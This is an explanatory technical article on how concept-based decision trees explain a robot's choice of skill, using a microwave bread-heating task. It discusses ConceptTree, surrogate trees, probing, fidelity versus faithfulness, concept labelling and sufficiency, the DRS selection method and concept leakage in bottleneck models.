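# Explaining a robot's choice of skill with concepts and decision trees

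## What the explanation has to show, and three ways to get it

In many robots that handle objects, one part of the control system chooses what to do next, such as opening a door or pouring from a kettle, and another part moves the arm to do it. When the part that chooses is a neural network, it outputs the choice without a reason. One family of methods explains the choice with concepts and a decision tree. The concepts are statements about the scene that a person can check by looking, and the tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to those statements to reach the choice.

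A robot arm is heating bread. The microwave door is open, the bread is inside, and the next step is to close the door, but the control system selects "open the microwave". Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this mistake in *ConceptTree*, from their work with a real robot arm. The network that processes the camera image may have misjudged the door or the bread, or it may have judged both correctly and the rule that uses those judgments to choose a skill was wrong. An engineer can't tell which from the selected skill alone, yet the repair depends on it. A misjudged door calls for more training images of doors, a misjudged loaf for more images of bread, and a bad rule for neither. Better motor control will not help either, because a robot "may execute the wrong subtask perfectly", as Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *τ0-VLA*, a paper on a two-layer robot system.

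### The case as a tree of three tests

A skill is a reusable behaviour lasting many time steps that the robot can select as one unit. The bread task has five: open the microwave, close it, set its switch, move the bread into the microwave, and move the bread onto a plate. The robot's high-level policy selects the next skill, and its low-level policy turns that skill into motor commands. A full run takes seven selections because the robot has to open and close the door twice.

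A concept is a statement about the scene or the robot that a person can understand and check, such as "bread inside microwave" or "microwave door open". Wen and colleagues use eleven of them for this task. A network gives each one a concept value, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the concept holds in the current image. The decision tree compares one value at a time with a threshold, and each answer leads either to another test or to a skill. The trees for this task contain about a dozen tests. Three are enough to show the mechanism, if one leaves out the switch and the plate:

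| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bread inside microwave? | close the microwave | go to test 2 |
| 2. Bread on the counter? | go to test 3 | open the microwave |
| 3. Microwave door open? | move the bread into the microwave | open the microwave |

A concept counts as true here only if the camera shows it. When the bread is behind the microwave's closed door, the camera shows it neither inside the microwave nor on the counter, so the tree selects "open the microwave", which is right once the bread is hot. The decision path is the sequence of tests that one input passes through from the top of the tree to the choice. For bread on the counter next to an open microwave, the tests find that the bread is not inside, that it is on the counter, and that the door is open, so the tree selects moving the bread in.

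In the mistaken choice, the network gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578 in the tree that Wen and colleagues had trained. The test therefore came out as "no" although the bread was inside. In the small tree, the same reading leads to test 2. The bread is not on the counter either, so the path ends at "open the microwave" without testing whether the door is already open. An engineer watching a robot reach for the handle of an open door would probably suspect the door reading first and start work on the wrong part of the system.

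A useful explanation of a skill choice has to give the scene conditions the choice depended on and the rule that led from them to the skill, in terms concrete enough to check against the camera image. It also has to be true of the policy that made the choice, which is much harder to establish.

### What current systems show of their choices

The most capable systems of 2025 and 2026 use a large pretrained model as the high-level policy. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a Google model that plans the steps of a task and passes them to a separate vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Other systems do both jobs in one network. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain that π0.5 predicts a subtask in text before it predicts its actions. According to Cai and colleagues, most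 two-layer systems produce each subtask in a single pass through the network without comparing alternatives, so an engineer has little to read except the subtask itself.

A subtask written in plain words is easy to read, but it is the robot's choice, not the reason for it. Some VLAs also generate written reasoning before they act. It is unclear whether that text controls the action, and the evidence conflicts even for a single model, DeepThinkVLA. In an example from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the model's text falsely stated that the arm was already grasping a packet of cream cheese. Correcting the statement and the intention that went with it barely changed the actions that followed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests the text does affect the action. When the model received a corrupted instruction together with the reasoning it had generated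 for the clean one, it regained 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption.

The two results may be compatible. The second comes from simulated tasks in which language alone determines the goal, so the text carried information that the model could not get elsewhere. But the camera can also show the state of the gripper. If this reading is right, written reasoning is least dependable in statements about the visible scene, which is where the bread robot needs it.

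### Why a heat map over pixels falls short

An older way to explain networks that work on images is the heat map, or saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the output. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways of making one. Researchers can alter parts of the image and record how the policy's output changes, or they can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Both methods give every pixel a score, and high-scoring areas appear bright on the map.

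Suppose the bright patch covers the microwave, so that the door, the bread and the casing all lie within it. A policy that reacted to the open door could produce this map, but so could one that reacted to the bread or to a white box of about that size. These policies would behave differently with a black microwave, but we can't tell them apart from the map.

Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, using the example of a car. A heat map that highlights the car doesn't show whether its model or its colour mattered. They also trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, and common heat-map methods marked the box. Their own concept-based test indicated that the network had learned to separate dark objects from light ones, and that it treated the orange box as a dark object. To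 check this, they varied the brightness of the box and tracked how the network's confidence changed. An engineer with only the heat map would have had no particular reason to test the robot on a pale obstacle.

A heat map also leaves out the rule. Test 2 in the small tree can depend on the counter being empty, but a bright patch over bare counter gives little hint that the absence of bread mattered. Heat maps can still help, since a bright patch over a window or a passer-by would alert an engineer to a policy that depends on something irrelevant. Sagar and colleagues therefore go too far in calling highlighting parts of an image "not useful" for robot decisions. For the bread robot, though, the map would only narrow the search to the microwave.

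### Three arrangements of concepts, tree and policy

Concepts and trees can do better, but how much an explanation built from them can prove depends on which model is running the robot.

The tree can be the policy, as in ConceptTree. A network turns the image into concept values, the tree uses those values to choose a skill, and the robot carries out that skill. Because the tree alone makes the choice, its decision path shows how the concept values led to the skill. Anyone can confirm this by changing a value and following the tests again. The path does not explain the concept values themselves, such as why the network gave the bread 0.555 and not 0.9, and a value may also depend on things in the image that the concept's name does not cover. For a robot that already runs a black-box policy, this approach helps only if its builders are willing to replace that policy and accept whatever performance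 the tree reaches.

A tree can instead imitate a trained policy. The builders record which skill the policy selects in many situations and fit a tree to the records. The tree is then a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read in place of the black-box policy it imitates. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites VIPER, a 2018 method that copies neural-network policies into trees, as an example. The last stage of *SkillTree*'s own method is similar, although the policy it copies is already a soft tree, in which each test gives a probability of going left or right. A surrogate's decision path always describes how the surrogate chooses a skill, but while the original policy still runs the robot, the path may not describe how the robot chooses. If the builders replace the original with the surrogate, the path does describe the robot's choice, because the tree is then the policy.

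Researchers can also leave the trained policy in control and look for concepts inside it. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from those numbers. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained probes on each of the 33 hidden layers of the language model inside OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. The concepts they were trained to predict included whether a container was open and whether an object was inside it, the same conditions at issue in the bread task.

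Probing has the advantage of examining the policy that actually runs the robot. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the policy may not use it. For example, the position of the plate may be easy to read from a layer but have no effect on the next skill. BaTCAVe, the method of Sagar and colleagues, also measures whether a small shift of the activations in a concept's direction would push the output towards the behaviour being explained. This gives the engineer a score for each concept but no rule that combines them, so a decision tree would have to come from another method.

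### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation of a policy is judged by two standards, fidelity and faithfulness. Fidelity is how often the explanation's predicted choice matches the policy's actual choice. To measure it for a surrogate, one runs the surrogate and the policy on the same situations and divides the number of matches by the number of situations. Ten runs of the bread task contain seventy choices, so a surrogate that matches the policy on 63 of them has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Faithfulness is whether the factors an explanation names are the ones that produce the policy's choice.

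A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still fail on faithfulness. The eleven concepts for the bread task include both "bread inside microwave" and "object inside microwave". Only bread goes into the microwave in this task, so the two concepts are true in exactly the same images. A trained policy might select "close the microwave" whenever any object is visible inside, while the surrogate's first test is "bread inside microwave". The surrogate would still predict all seventy choices correctly, and it would do as well on seven thousand from the same task. An engineer who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the robot closes the door only when bread is inside.

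Then somebody leaves a metal spoon in the open microwave while the bread is still on the counter. The surrogate's path leads to "move the bread into the microwave", but the policy selects "close the microwave", and the next skill in the sequence is to set the switch. More recordings of ordinary runs could not have exposed the error, because the two concepts always change together in those runs, and exposing it requires a situation in which one changes without the other.

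The literature does not use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" consistently. Cheng and colleagues treat them as one metric and describe a test in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses "faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a VLA's written plan and the outcome of its actions. This is closer to fidelity, because it concerns agreement between the explanation and the behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. An explanation can look plausible beside the action and still be only loosely connected to that process, as the surrogate was before the spoon example.

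A fidelity score means something different in each arrangement. Where the tree is the policy, fidelity is 100 per cent by construction, so the score provides no evidence. For a surrogate tree, high fidelity is a minimum requirement, because wherever the tree and the policy disagree, the decision path explains a choice the policy did not make. Probes often predict no skill, so there is nothing to score. Evidence for a probe-based explanation has to come from changing the scene or the activations and observing whether the policy's choice also changes.

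## Choosing the concepts and checking that they determine the skill

A decision tree can test only the concepts on its list. If the right skill depends on something missing from the list, better training will not help, and the decision path will still show a series of tests even though the tree could only guess. The list therefore needs a separate check, which an engineer can do on paper for the bread task before training anything.

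### From skills to candidate concepts

Wen and colleagues first give a large language model the task description, the skill library and the order in which an expert uses the skills. They ask it for statements that matter for choosing a skill and can be judged true or false from a single image. Each statement must belong to one of eight types, such as whether an object is visible, where it is, whether a container holds liquid, or whether an appliance door is open. Each type has a fixed naming pattern, and the model may not add new types.

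People then remove candidates that are ambiguous, invisible to the side camera, irrelevant to the choice of skill, or duplicates. The final lists contain 11 concepts for the bread task (Heat-Bread), 14 for serving a cola, 17 for putting away fruit and snacks, and 21 for brewing coffee.

The review was not strict and left in some redundant, ambiguous or useless concepts. "Bread on plate", "object on plate" and "plate contains object" are true in the same images throughout the bread task. "Bread on surface" is ambiguous once the bread lies on the plate, because a plate is arguably a surface too. The coffee list includes "gooseneck kettle pouring to funnel", although the robot returns its arm to a standard pose after every skill, so nothing should be pouring when it chooses the next one. A tree can leave out a useless concept, but a path that tests an ambiguous one is hard to check against the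 image.

Some of this filtering can be automated. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) builds image classifiers that first predict concepts and then choose a class from those concepts alone. It uses GPT-3 to list the features that identify each class, then discards phrases longer than 30 characters, near-synonyms, and concepts that the training images don't show or that the network can't learn. It also discards any concept worded too much like the name of a class, since repeating the answer does not explain it. A robot's list needs that filter too, because "kettle pouring to funnel" comes close to naming the skill of pouring from the kettle into the funnel. None of these filters tests whether the remaining concepts are together enough to determine the decision.

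### Labelling with a vision-language model

Wen and colleagues use a vision-language model (VLM), GPT-5.1, to label which concepts hold in each training image. The VLM receives an image with the full list of concepts and returns a 0 or a 1 for each. A much smaller network then learns to reproduce the labels, and the robot runs without the VLM.

The instructions tell the VLM to rely only on what is clearly visible and include the rule "If uncertain, output 0". This rule keeps the VLM from guessing, but it means a 0 can indicate either that a concept is false or that the VLM was uncertain. For example, a closed microwave with bread inside gets the same labels as a closed, empty one in a kitchen with no bread.

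The camera records ten frames a second, and the dataset keeps the first 50 frames after each skill starts. To save queries, the VLM labels only the first of these frames, and its labels are applied to all 50. Heat-Bread has 1,750 training frames from five runs of seven skills, so the VLM labels just 35 images. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that later frames sometimes no longer fit their labels, but report that the shortcut works well in practice. The errors will be systematic, though, since the door may be half open five seconds into "open the microwave" and every such frame is still labeled "closed".

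### Why similarity scores are a poor substitute

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid labelling by scoring images with CLIP, a pretrained model that converts images and texts into vectors and measures how well they match. They score every training image against every concept phrase, then train each output of the concept layer to rise and fall with the scores for its phrase.

A high match score between an image and a phrase is weak evidence that the phrase is true of the image. For example, a picture of bread beside a microwave can match "bread inside microwave" well because it contains both objects. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests this directly by comparing images of the same class with and without a given concept. On datasets of birds and monuments, the two groups had almost identical average scores. The images without the concept scored higher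 in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The robot results support the same conclusion. When Wen and colleagues replaced the VLM's labels with CLIP scores and changed nothing else in their system, performance dropped on all four tasks and the trees grew larger. They also compared the CLIP-based method of Oikarinen and colleagues with a model trained on the VLM's labels. On Heat-Bread, the CLIP-based model had a completion rate (the share of an episode's skill choices made correctly before the first wrong one) of 11.7 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for the other model. Both chose skills with the same kind of linear classifier and had the previous step's concepts as extra input, so most of the gap probably comes from the labels.

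VLM labels are better than CLIP scores, but spatial relations remain difficult for VLMs. In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, S N and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to list the spatial relations between objects in simulated robot scenes, then scored the lists by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls with both missing and false entries. The best model, gemini-3.1-pro, scored 0.567 with a fixed camera and 0.377 with a camera on the robot's wrist. The average score across all the models was 0.278 for "left of", 0.191 for "inside" and 0.153 for "contains".

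These scores understate how well a VLM would label the bread task. The models had to produce about 42 relations per image from pictures only 128 pixels wide, which is much harder than answering eleven yes-or-no questions, and most of the ten were small open models that lowered the averages. But containment was the hardest relation, so a VLM might still mislabel "bread inside microwave".

### Human labels and how to need fewer of them

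People could label the images instead, but the usual objection is that this takes too much work. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, the number of labels needed can be enormous. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reached about the same reward with 300 to 5,000 concept labels per task as an earlier method did with one to fifteen million.

LICORICE spreads the labelling over training because, as the policy improves, it reaches scenes that earlier versions never reached. It keeps only a random fraction of the frames, usually a tenth, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It then picks the remaining images on which five separately trained concept networks disagree most. The disagreement score for an image is 1 minus the share of networks that give the most common answer, so if three networks predict "door open" and two predict "door closed",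 the score is 0.4.

The choice of images to label made a large difference in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. With 300 labels, LICORICE earned 99 per cent of the best achievable reward, compared with 89 per cent when the labelled frames came from random moments and 46 per cent when they were the first 300. The "human" labels in these experiments came from the game's own code, so they contained no human mistakes.

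Ye and colleagues also tried the VLM GPT-4o as the labeller. In DoorKey it was wrong 38 per cent of the time about whether the door was open, where random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, and the reward fell to 83 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and results from a drawn grid may not carry over to a real kitchen. But the average error over all twelve DoorKey concepts was 30 per cent, which would not have shown an engineer that the door concept was among the worst, so VLM labels need to be checked concept by concept.

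There is little reason not to check the concept labels for a task like Heat-Bread. Its 35 images and 11 concepts make 385 yes-or-no answers, and all four of Wen and colleagues' tasks together make 2,935, which one person could check in a day or so. LICORICE's lesson about which images to label matters more here. All 35 images come from runs in the expert's order, so none of them shows the kitchen after a mistake, and a robot that makes its own choices will eventually see the kitchen in that state.

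### Same concepts, same skill

Even if every label is correct, the list of concepts may be too short to determine the skill. For the list to be sufficient, any two situations with the same concept labels must call for the same skill. One can check this by grouping the training images by their 0-or-1 labels and looking for a group that contains more than one skill. Grouping by the network's concept values instead would make the test always pass, because no two images produce exactly the same decimals.

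Heat-Bread fails. The table gives the expert's seven steps with what the camera shows before each one and what it showed one step earlier.

| Step | Correct skill | Scene now | Scene one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the microwave | door closed, bread on counter | none |
| 2 | move the bread into the microwave | door open, bread on counter | door closed, bread on counter |
| 3 | close the microwave | door open, bread inside | door open, bread on counter |
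| 4 | set the switch | door closed, bread out of sight | door open, bread inside |
| 5 | open the microwave | door closed, bread out of sight | door closed, bread out of sight |
| 6 | move the bread onto the plate | door open, bread inside | door closed, bread out of sight |
| 7 | close the microwave | door open, bread on plate | door open, bread inside |

The bread is cold before step 3 and hot before step 6, but no concept on the list records heat, so the two scenes have the same description. Steps 4 and 5 also share a description, because no concept records whether the robot has set the switch. The missing concept may be due to the prompt rather than an oversight by the language model, because the only appliance state the prompt allowed was an open door.

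A tree given only the current concepts must choose the same skill at step 3 as at step 6, and the same skill at step 4 as at step 5. Its best policy is to close the door whenever the bread is inside and to set the switch whenever the door is closed and the bread is hidden. It then gets steps 1 to 4 right and fails at step 5, where it sets the switch a second time. Any other choice fails sooner. Even if every concept is read perfectly, the completion rate can't exceed 4 out of 7, or 57 per cent. This ceiling is deduced from Wen and colleagues' skill order and concept list; they don't report it themselves.

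Their tree without history reached 35.7 per cent, or two and a half of the seven steps. One likely reason for the shortfall is that they weighted the training images so that every skill counted equally. "Close the microwave" occurs twice in each run and "move the bread onto the plate" once, so each image of closing counts half as much. Where steps 3 and 6 look alike, moving the bread to the plate therefore outweighs closing the door by two to one. A tree that follows the weights takes the bread out cold at step 3 and completes only two steps, or 29 per cent. The reported average is a little higher, perhaps because small differences in the concept values sometimes separated the two scenes.

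### What the previous step adds

Wen and colleagues remedy this by also giving the tree the concepts from the previous step, which doubles its inputs from 11 to 22. In the table, the combination of the last two columns is different for every step. At step 3, the previous concepts show the bread on the counter, while at step 6 they show it behind a closed door. A perfect score is now possible with these concepts, and the completion rate rose to 84.6 per cent. The remaining errors must come from misread concepts or from a tree that learned the wrong rule from its five training runs.

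History can substitute for the missing concept, but the two are not equivalent. If the robot reaches for the switch and misses, the next image shows a closed door, as did the one before. The tree classifies this as step 5, and the robot opens the door while the bread is still cold. The evaluation would rarely reveal this problem because, after a wrong choice, the experimenters had the robot carry out the correct skill before it continued. The previous scene was therefore nearly always the one the expert would have seen. Where the camera can see the position of the switch, a concept for it would be safer than history and would make the decision path easier to read.

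One step of memory may also be too short. In the coffee task, the robot fills the gooseneck kettle, pours a little water to preheat, and then pours the rest. No concept records how much water the kettle holds, so if little coffee has dripped into the pot after the first pour, the preheating step and the main pour look the same in the current and previous images. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a more selective approach. The VLM that proposes the features also marks those that need several frames, such as a skier's sideways speed.

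The test can also show when a tree is using information it should not have. In the cola task, the robot puts a straw in the cup at step 5 and throws away the can at step 6. The list has no concept for the straw, so the scenes before these two steps should have the same description. By the same reasoning as before, a tree without history could complete at most 5 of the 9 steps, or 56 per cent. Tossing a coin at both steps would raise the average only to 61 per cent, but Wen and colleagues report 78.4 per cent.

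The values of other concepts must contain information about the straw, unless some listed concept changes between the two scenes in a way the skill names don't show. For example, the value of "cup contains liquid" might be slightly higher when a straw is in the cup. This is leakage, information in a concept value beyond what the concept's name describes. It raised the score here, but an engineer reading the path would see a test for liquid where the tree had in effect tested for a straw.

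### Adding a concept when two cases collide

The grouping test can guide the choice of concepts from the start. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) begins with no concepts. The robot tries its skills, and the system looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that its current concepts don't distinguish. It shows the pair to GPT-5 and asks for a statement that distinguishes them. The system keeps the statement only if it also helps explain the other recorded attempts. For example, if "move the bread into the microwave" worked with the door open and failed with it closed, GPT-5 could propose "microwave door open".

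Working from such pairs was much better than asking for a list outright. In a simulated kitchen, where the robot used its concepts to plan tasks it had not seen, SkillWrapper solved 74 per cent of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the hard ones. A version that showed the model all the images and asked for concepts in batches solved 23 and 2 per cent. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) instead uses a VLM to propose many candidates and a search to try out subsets of them, but scoring a single subset can take many seconds.

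SkillWrapper might not repair the Heat-Bread list, however, because it looks for conditions under which a skill works. The robot can close the door or take out the bread equally well at step 3 and at step 6, but only one of these actions is right at each step. Yang and colleagues leave that choice to a planner that is given the goal. A tree that chooses skills without a planner needs concepts for what is appropriate as well as what is possible, so the situations to compare are those in which the expert chose different skills.

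### Selecting concepts by their consequences

A list can pass the test and still contain unnecessary concepts. Four of the eleven Heat-Bread concepts (door open, bread visible, bread inside the microwave, bread on the plate) separate all the scenes in the table that the full list can separate. With longer lists, choosing concepts by hand becomes hard. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) starts from as many as 228 candidates and proves that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

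Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), refines the test by asking how much a confusion would cost. It relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The Q-distance between two situations is the largest difference in Q-value that any single action shows:

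D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a concept list is the largest Q-distance between any two situations that the list describes identically. If ε is small, the list confuses only situations in which each action has nearly the same consequences. Raman and colleagues use an earlier theorem to bound the reward lost by deciding from the concepts instead of the full situation:

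V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V\* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and V_c that of the best policy restricted to the chosen concepts.

Suppose that finishing the bread task earns a reward of 1, that γ is 0.9 per skill, and that putting cold bread on the plate ruins the task. Moving the bread to the plate then has a Q-value of 0.9 before step 6, with one more skill to go, and 0 before step 3. The Q-distance is at least 0.9, so the criterion identifies the same pair as the table. The bound is less useful because, when ε is 0.9, it allows a loss of up to 180 in a task whose total reward never exceeds 1. It would be informative only for ε below 0.005. In practice, the bound gives a reason to prefer lists with a small ε, but it is too loose to predict performance.

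Given a budget of k concepts, DRS looks for the set that minimises the total Q-distance between situations it fails to separate. The set must also separate a fixed share, normally 75 per cent, of the pairs in which the original policy acts differently. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which has to separate pairs in order of their Q-distance, finds the smallest possible ε for k concepts. If the Q-values are wrong by up to δ, ε is at most 4δ worse. They dropped the ordering requirement in their experiments because it hurt performance, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

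They tested it on four games and a simulation of insulin dosing, choosing a quarter of the candidate concepts each time. When the policy received the true concept values, DRS did better than the best of three simpler selection methods in four of the five environments. The margin ranged from 5 per cent in a boxing game to 159 per cent in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. DRS did poorly in Pong. When a network predicted the concepts from images, DRS or its variant for noisy concepts was best or close to it in all four environments tested.

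DRS also chose sensible concepts. In a grid world with a key and a door, it consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the two non-random alternatives left out. A test on bird photographs is weaker evidence for the method. DRS recovered the 112 concepts that earlier researchers had selected by hand from 312, but so did a rule that took the concepts that varied most between images.

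The variant for noisy concepts gives one reason not to remove duplicates. If a network reads a concept correctly with probability p, two situations that differ in that concept get different readings with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that the network is right about both or wrong about both. At 95 per cent accuracy this is 90.5 per cent. If a second concept separates the same two situations and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one reading differs rises to 99.1 per cent. "Object inside microwave" could therefore protect the bread robot against a misreading of "bread inside microwave". In practice the same network reads both concepts from the same image and will often get both wrong together, so the gain is probably small. Keeping both also means that the tree may test either concept in place of the other.

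Expert demonstrations alone don't give a robot Q-values, but a simpler form of DRS works without them. For the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues set the distance between two images to 1 if their class labels differed and to 0 otherwise. If skills replace classes, this becomes the same-concepts, same-skill test with a limit on the number of concepts.

DRS can select only from the concepts that were proposed. Before selecting, it also merges situations that the full candidate list describes identically, to keep the computation manageable. For Heat-Bread without history, DRS would merge steps 3 and 6, and their Q-distance would never enter the calculation. The full candidate list therefore has to pass the grouping test before DRS shortens it.

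## Training a network to report the concepts

Once the list of concepts is settled and the training images are labelled, a network learns to assign each concept a value in unlabelled images. These values are the tree's only information about the scene. If "door open" gets a high value when the door is shut, anyone who compares the tree's path with the image can spot the mistake. A value that is right about the door but also carries information about something else is harder to notice.

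### The concept bottleneck model

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary image network into one that decides from concepts. They resized one layer to have one output per concept and trained each output to match that concept's labels. The later layers receive only these outputs. They tested the design on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur the model reported is actually a flaw in the image, they can correct that value, and the model recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

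The part of the model that reads the image and the part that makes the decision can be trained separately or together. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the concept values predicted by the trained first part, including the errors. Joint training adds the concept loss and the decision loss and adjusts both parts at once, so a wrong decision also changes how the network computes the concepts. On the bird photographs, joint training misclassified 19.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for independent training and 24.3 per cent for sequential training. An ordinary network without concepts misclassified 17.5 per cent. The concept error was about 3 per cent with all three training methods.

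Koh and colleagues warned that editing a concept's value makes sense only if the network's concepts match the true ones. They proposed estimating the match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images, but later experiments showed that high accuracy is not enough.

### ConceptTree's concept layer

Wen and colleagues train far less of the network. The camera image goes into ResNet-18, a standard image network that had already learned from the ImageNet photo collection. Its weights stay frozen, and it turns each image into a list h of 512 numbers, or features. For each concept k, the concept layer multiplies every feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score z_k. A scaled sigmoid then turns the score into a value between 0 and 1:

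c_k = σ(p_k z_k + q_k), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The learned numbers p_k and q_k stretch and shift the score. A result of 0 inside the brackets gives a value of 0.5, and the bread value of 0.555 in the mistaken choice comes from a result of only 0.22. For Heat-Bread, the layer has 5,632 weights and 22 scaling numbers, and training it together with the tree takes less than two minutes.

The concept loss is binary cross-entropy, which for a label y of 0 or 1 is

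−[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

For a concept that is true, a value of 0.95 costs 0.05 and a value of 0.555 costs 0.59. Wen and colleagues add a skill loss. During training, a linear classifier takes the concept values and gives each skill a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's skill. The total is

L = L_concept + λ L_skill

After training, ConceptTree drops the classifier and fits the tree to the final concept values. This is sequential training when λ is 0, but with any higher λ the choice of skill also affects the concept values. Koh and colleagues apply their λ to the concept loss instead, so a large λ helps keep the concepts accurate in their model but can make them less accurate in ConceptTree.

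The classifier sees only the current image's values, even when the tree will also receive those of the previous step.

### A door value that also encodes the step

Steps 3 and 6 of Heat-Bread have the same concept labels but call for different skills, closing the door and moving the bread to the plate. If the values match the labels exactly, the classifier does best by giving each skill a probability of one half, which makes the skill loss ln 2, or 0.69, per image. The loss can fall further only if some value differs between the two steps.

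Suppose "door open" settles at 0.95 at step 3 and 0.75 at step 6, because the weights also reflect the position of the switch. Both values correctly indicate that the door is open, but the tree can test whether "door open" is above 0.85 to choose between closing the door and taking the bread out. The path then shows a test of the door, although the door is open in both cases. This problem, called leakage, makes a correct edit dangerous. If an engineer sets the value to 1 at step 6 to match what the camera shows, the robot closes the door on the finished bread.

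Whether training favours this distortion depends on λ. For one image from each step, lowering the second door value from 0.95 to 0.75 adds 0.24 to the concept loss, if that loss is a sum over the concepts. Telling the steps apart can lower the skill loss by up to 1.39. At λ = 0.1, that reduction is weighted down to 0.14, which is less than the added concept loss, so training doesn't favour this distortion, though it might favour a smaller one. At λ = 1, the reduction can be almost six times the added concept loss, so training favours the distortion.

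In the training frames, the arm's position may be an easier cue than the switch. The frames cover the first five seconds of each skill, when the arm is already moving towards the door or the bread, so its position shows which skill is running. When the robot chooses a skill, the arm is back in its standard pose, and anything the network learned from the arm's movement is useless or misleading.

### Demonstrations of leakage

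Leakage can occur without a skill loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network on handwritten digits to report two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false in every remaining image. A second network then predicted from the two reported values whether the digit was odd or even. Given the true labels, it could only have guessed, with 50 per cent accuracy, but with the reported values it reached 69 per cent. Training was sequential, so the reported values had never been adjusted to help with this prediction. They still helped because the "is a 4" value, for example, reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs between a 9 and a 0.

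A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had outputs for only two of them. A network given the true labels of those two scored an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, and each of its two outputs also carried information about the third concept.

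In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) found the same effect with decision trees, which makes their work the closest parallel to ConceptTree. They classified handwritten digits from concepts such as length and thickness, which are too few to identify every digit. A tree limited to 0-or-1 concepts was right 47.2 per cent of the time, with 89.9 per cent of the concepts correct. When they gave the decision loss ten times the weight of the concept loss and let the tree use the exact concept values, it was right 83.2 per cent of the time, but concept accuracy fell to 83.4 per cent, which made the explanation worse.

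However, concept accuracy does not always fall. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models of simple drawn shapes that differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the true concept labels replaced the predicted values, one model still made every decision correctly, but the other's task accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The part of that second model that makes the decision had learned to depend on small differences between predicted values that all rounded to the correct label.

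Parisini and colleagues also identify causes of leakage, at least three of which may apply to ConceptTree. One is a concept list that leaves out something the task needs, which raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Another is using a linear classifier on a task with a non-linear rule, which raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons because the concept values had to make up for what the classifier couldn't express. ConceptTree's skill loss passes through a linear classifier, even though the final policy is a tree. The third cause is too little weight on the concept loss.

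### What the λ experiment shows

Wen and colleagues tried six values of λ, all with the previous step's concepts as extra input. The table gives the average completion rate in per cent. The number in brackets is the maximum tree depth, which is the largest number of tests allowed on a path.

| λ | Coffee | Cola | Heat-Bread | Fruits-Snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 (10) | 90.0 (7) | 78.0 (4) | 95.6 (4) |
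| 0.05 | 58.9 (10) | 95.3 (7) | 76.9 (5) | 97.1 (4) |
| 0.1 | 58.6 (10) | 95.1 (4) | 84.6 (5) | 94.9 (4) |
| 0.2 | 70.9 (10) | 90.4 (6) | 80.6 (5) | 100.0 (4) |
| 0.5 | 66.6 (10) | 73.8 (8) | 78.3 (4) | 96.8 (4) |
| 1 | 80.4 (10) | 75.1 (8) | 74.0 (4) | 92.4 (4) |

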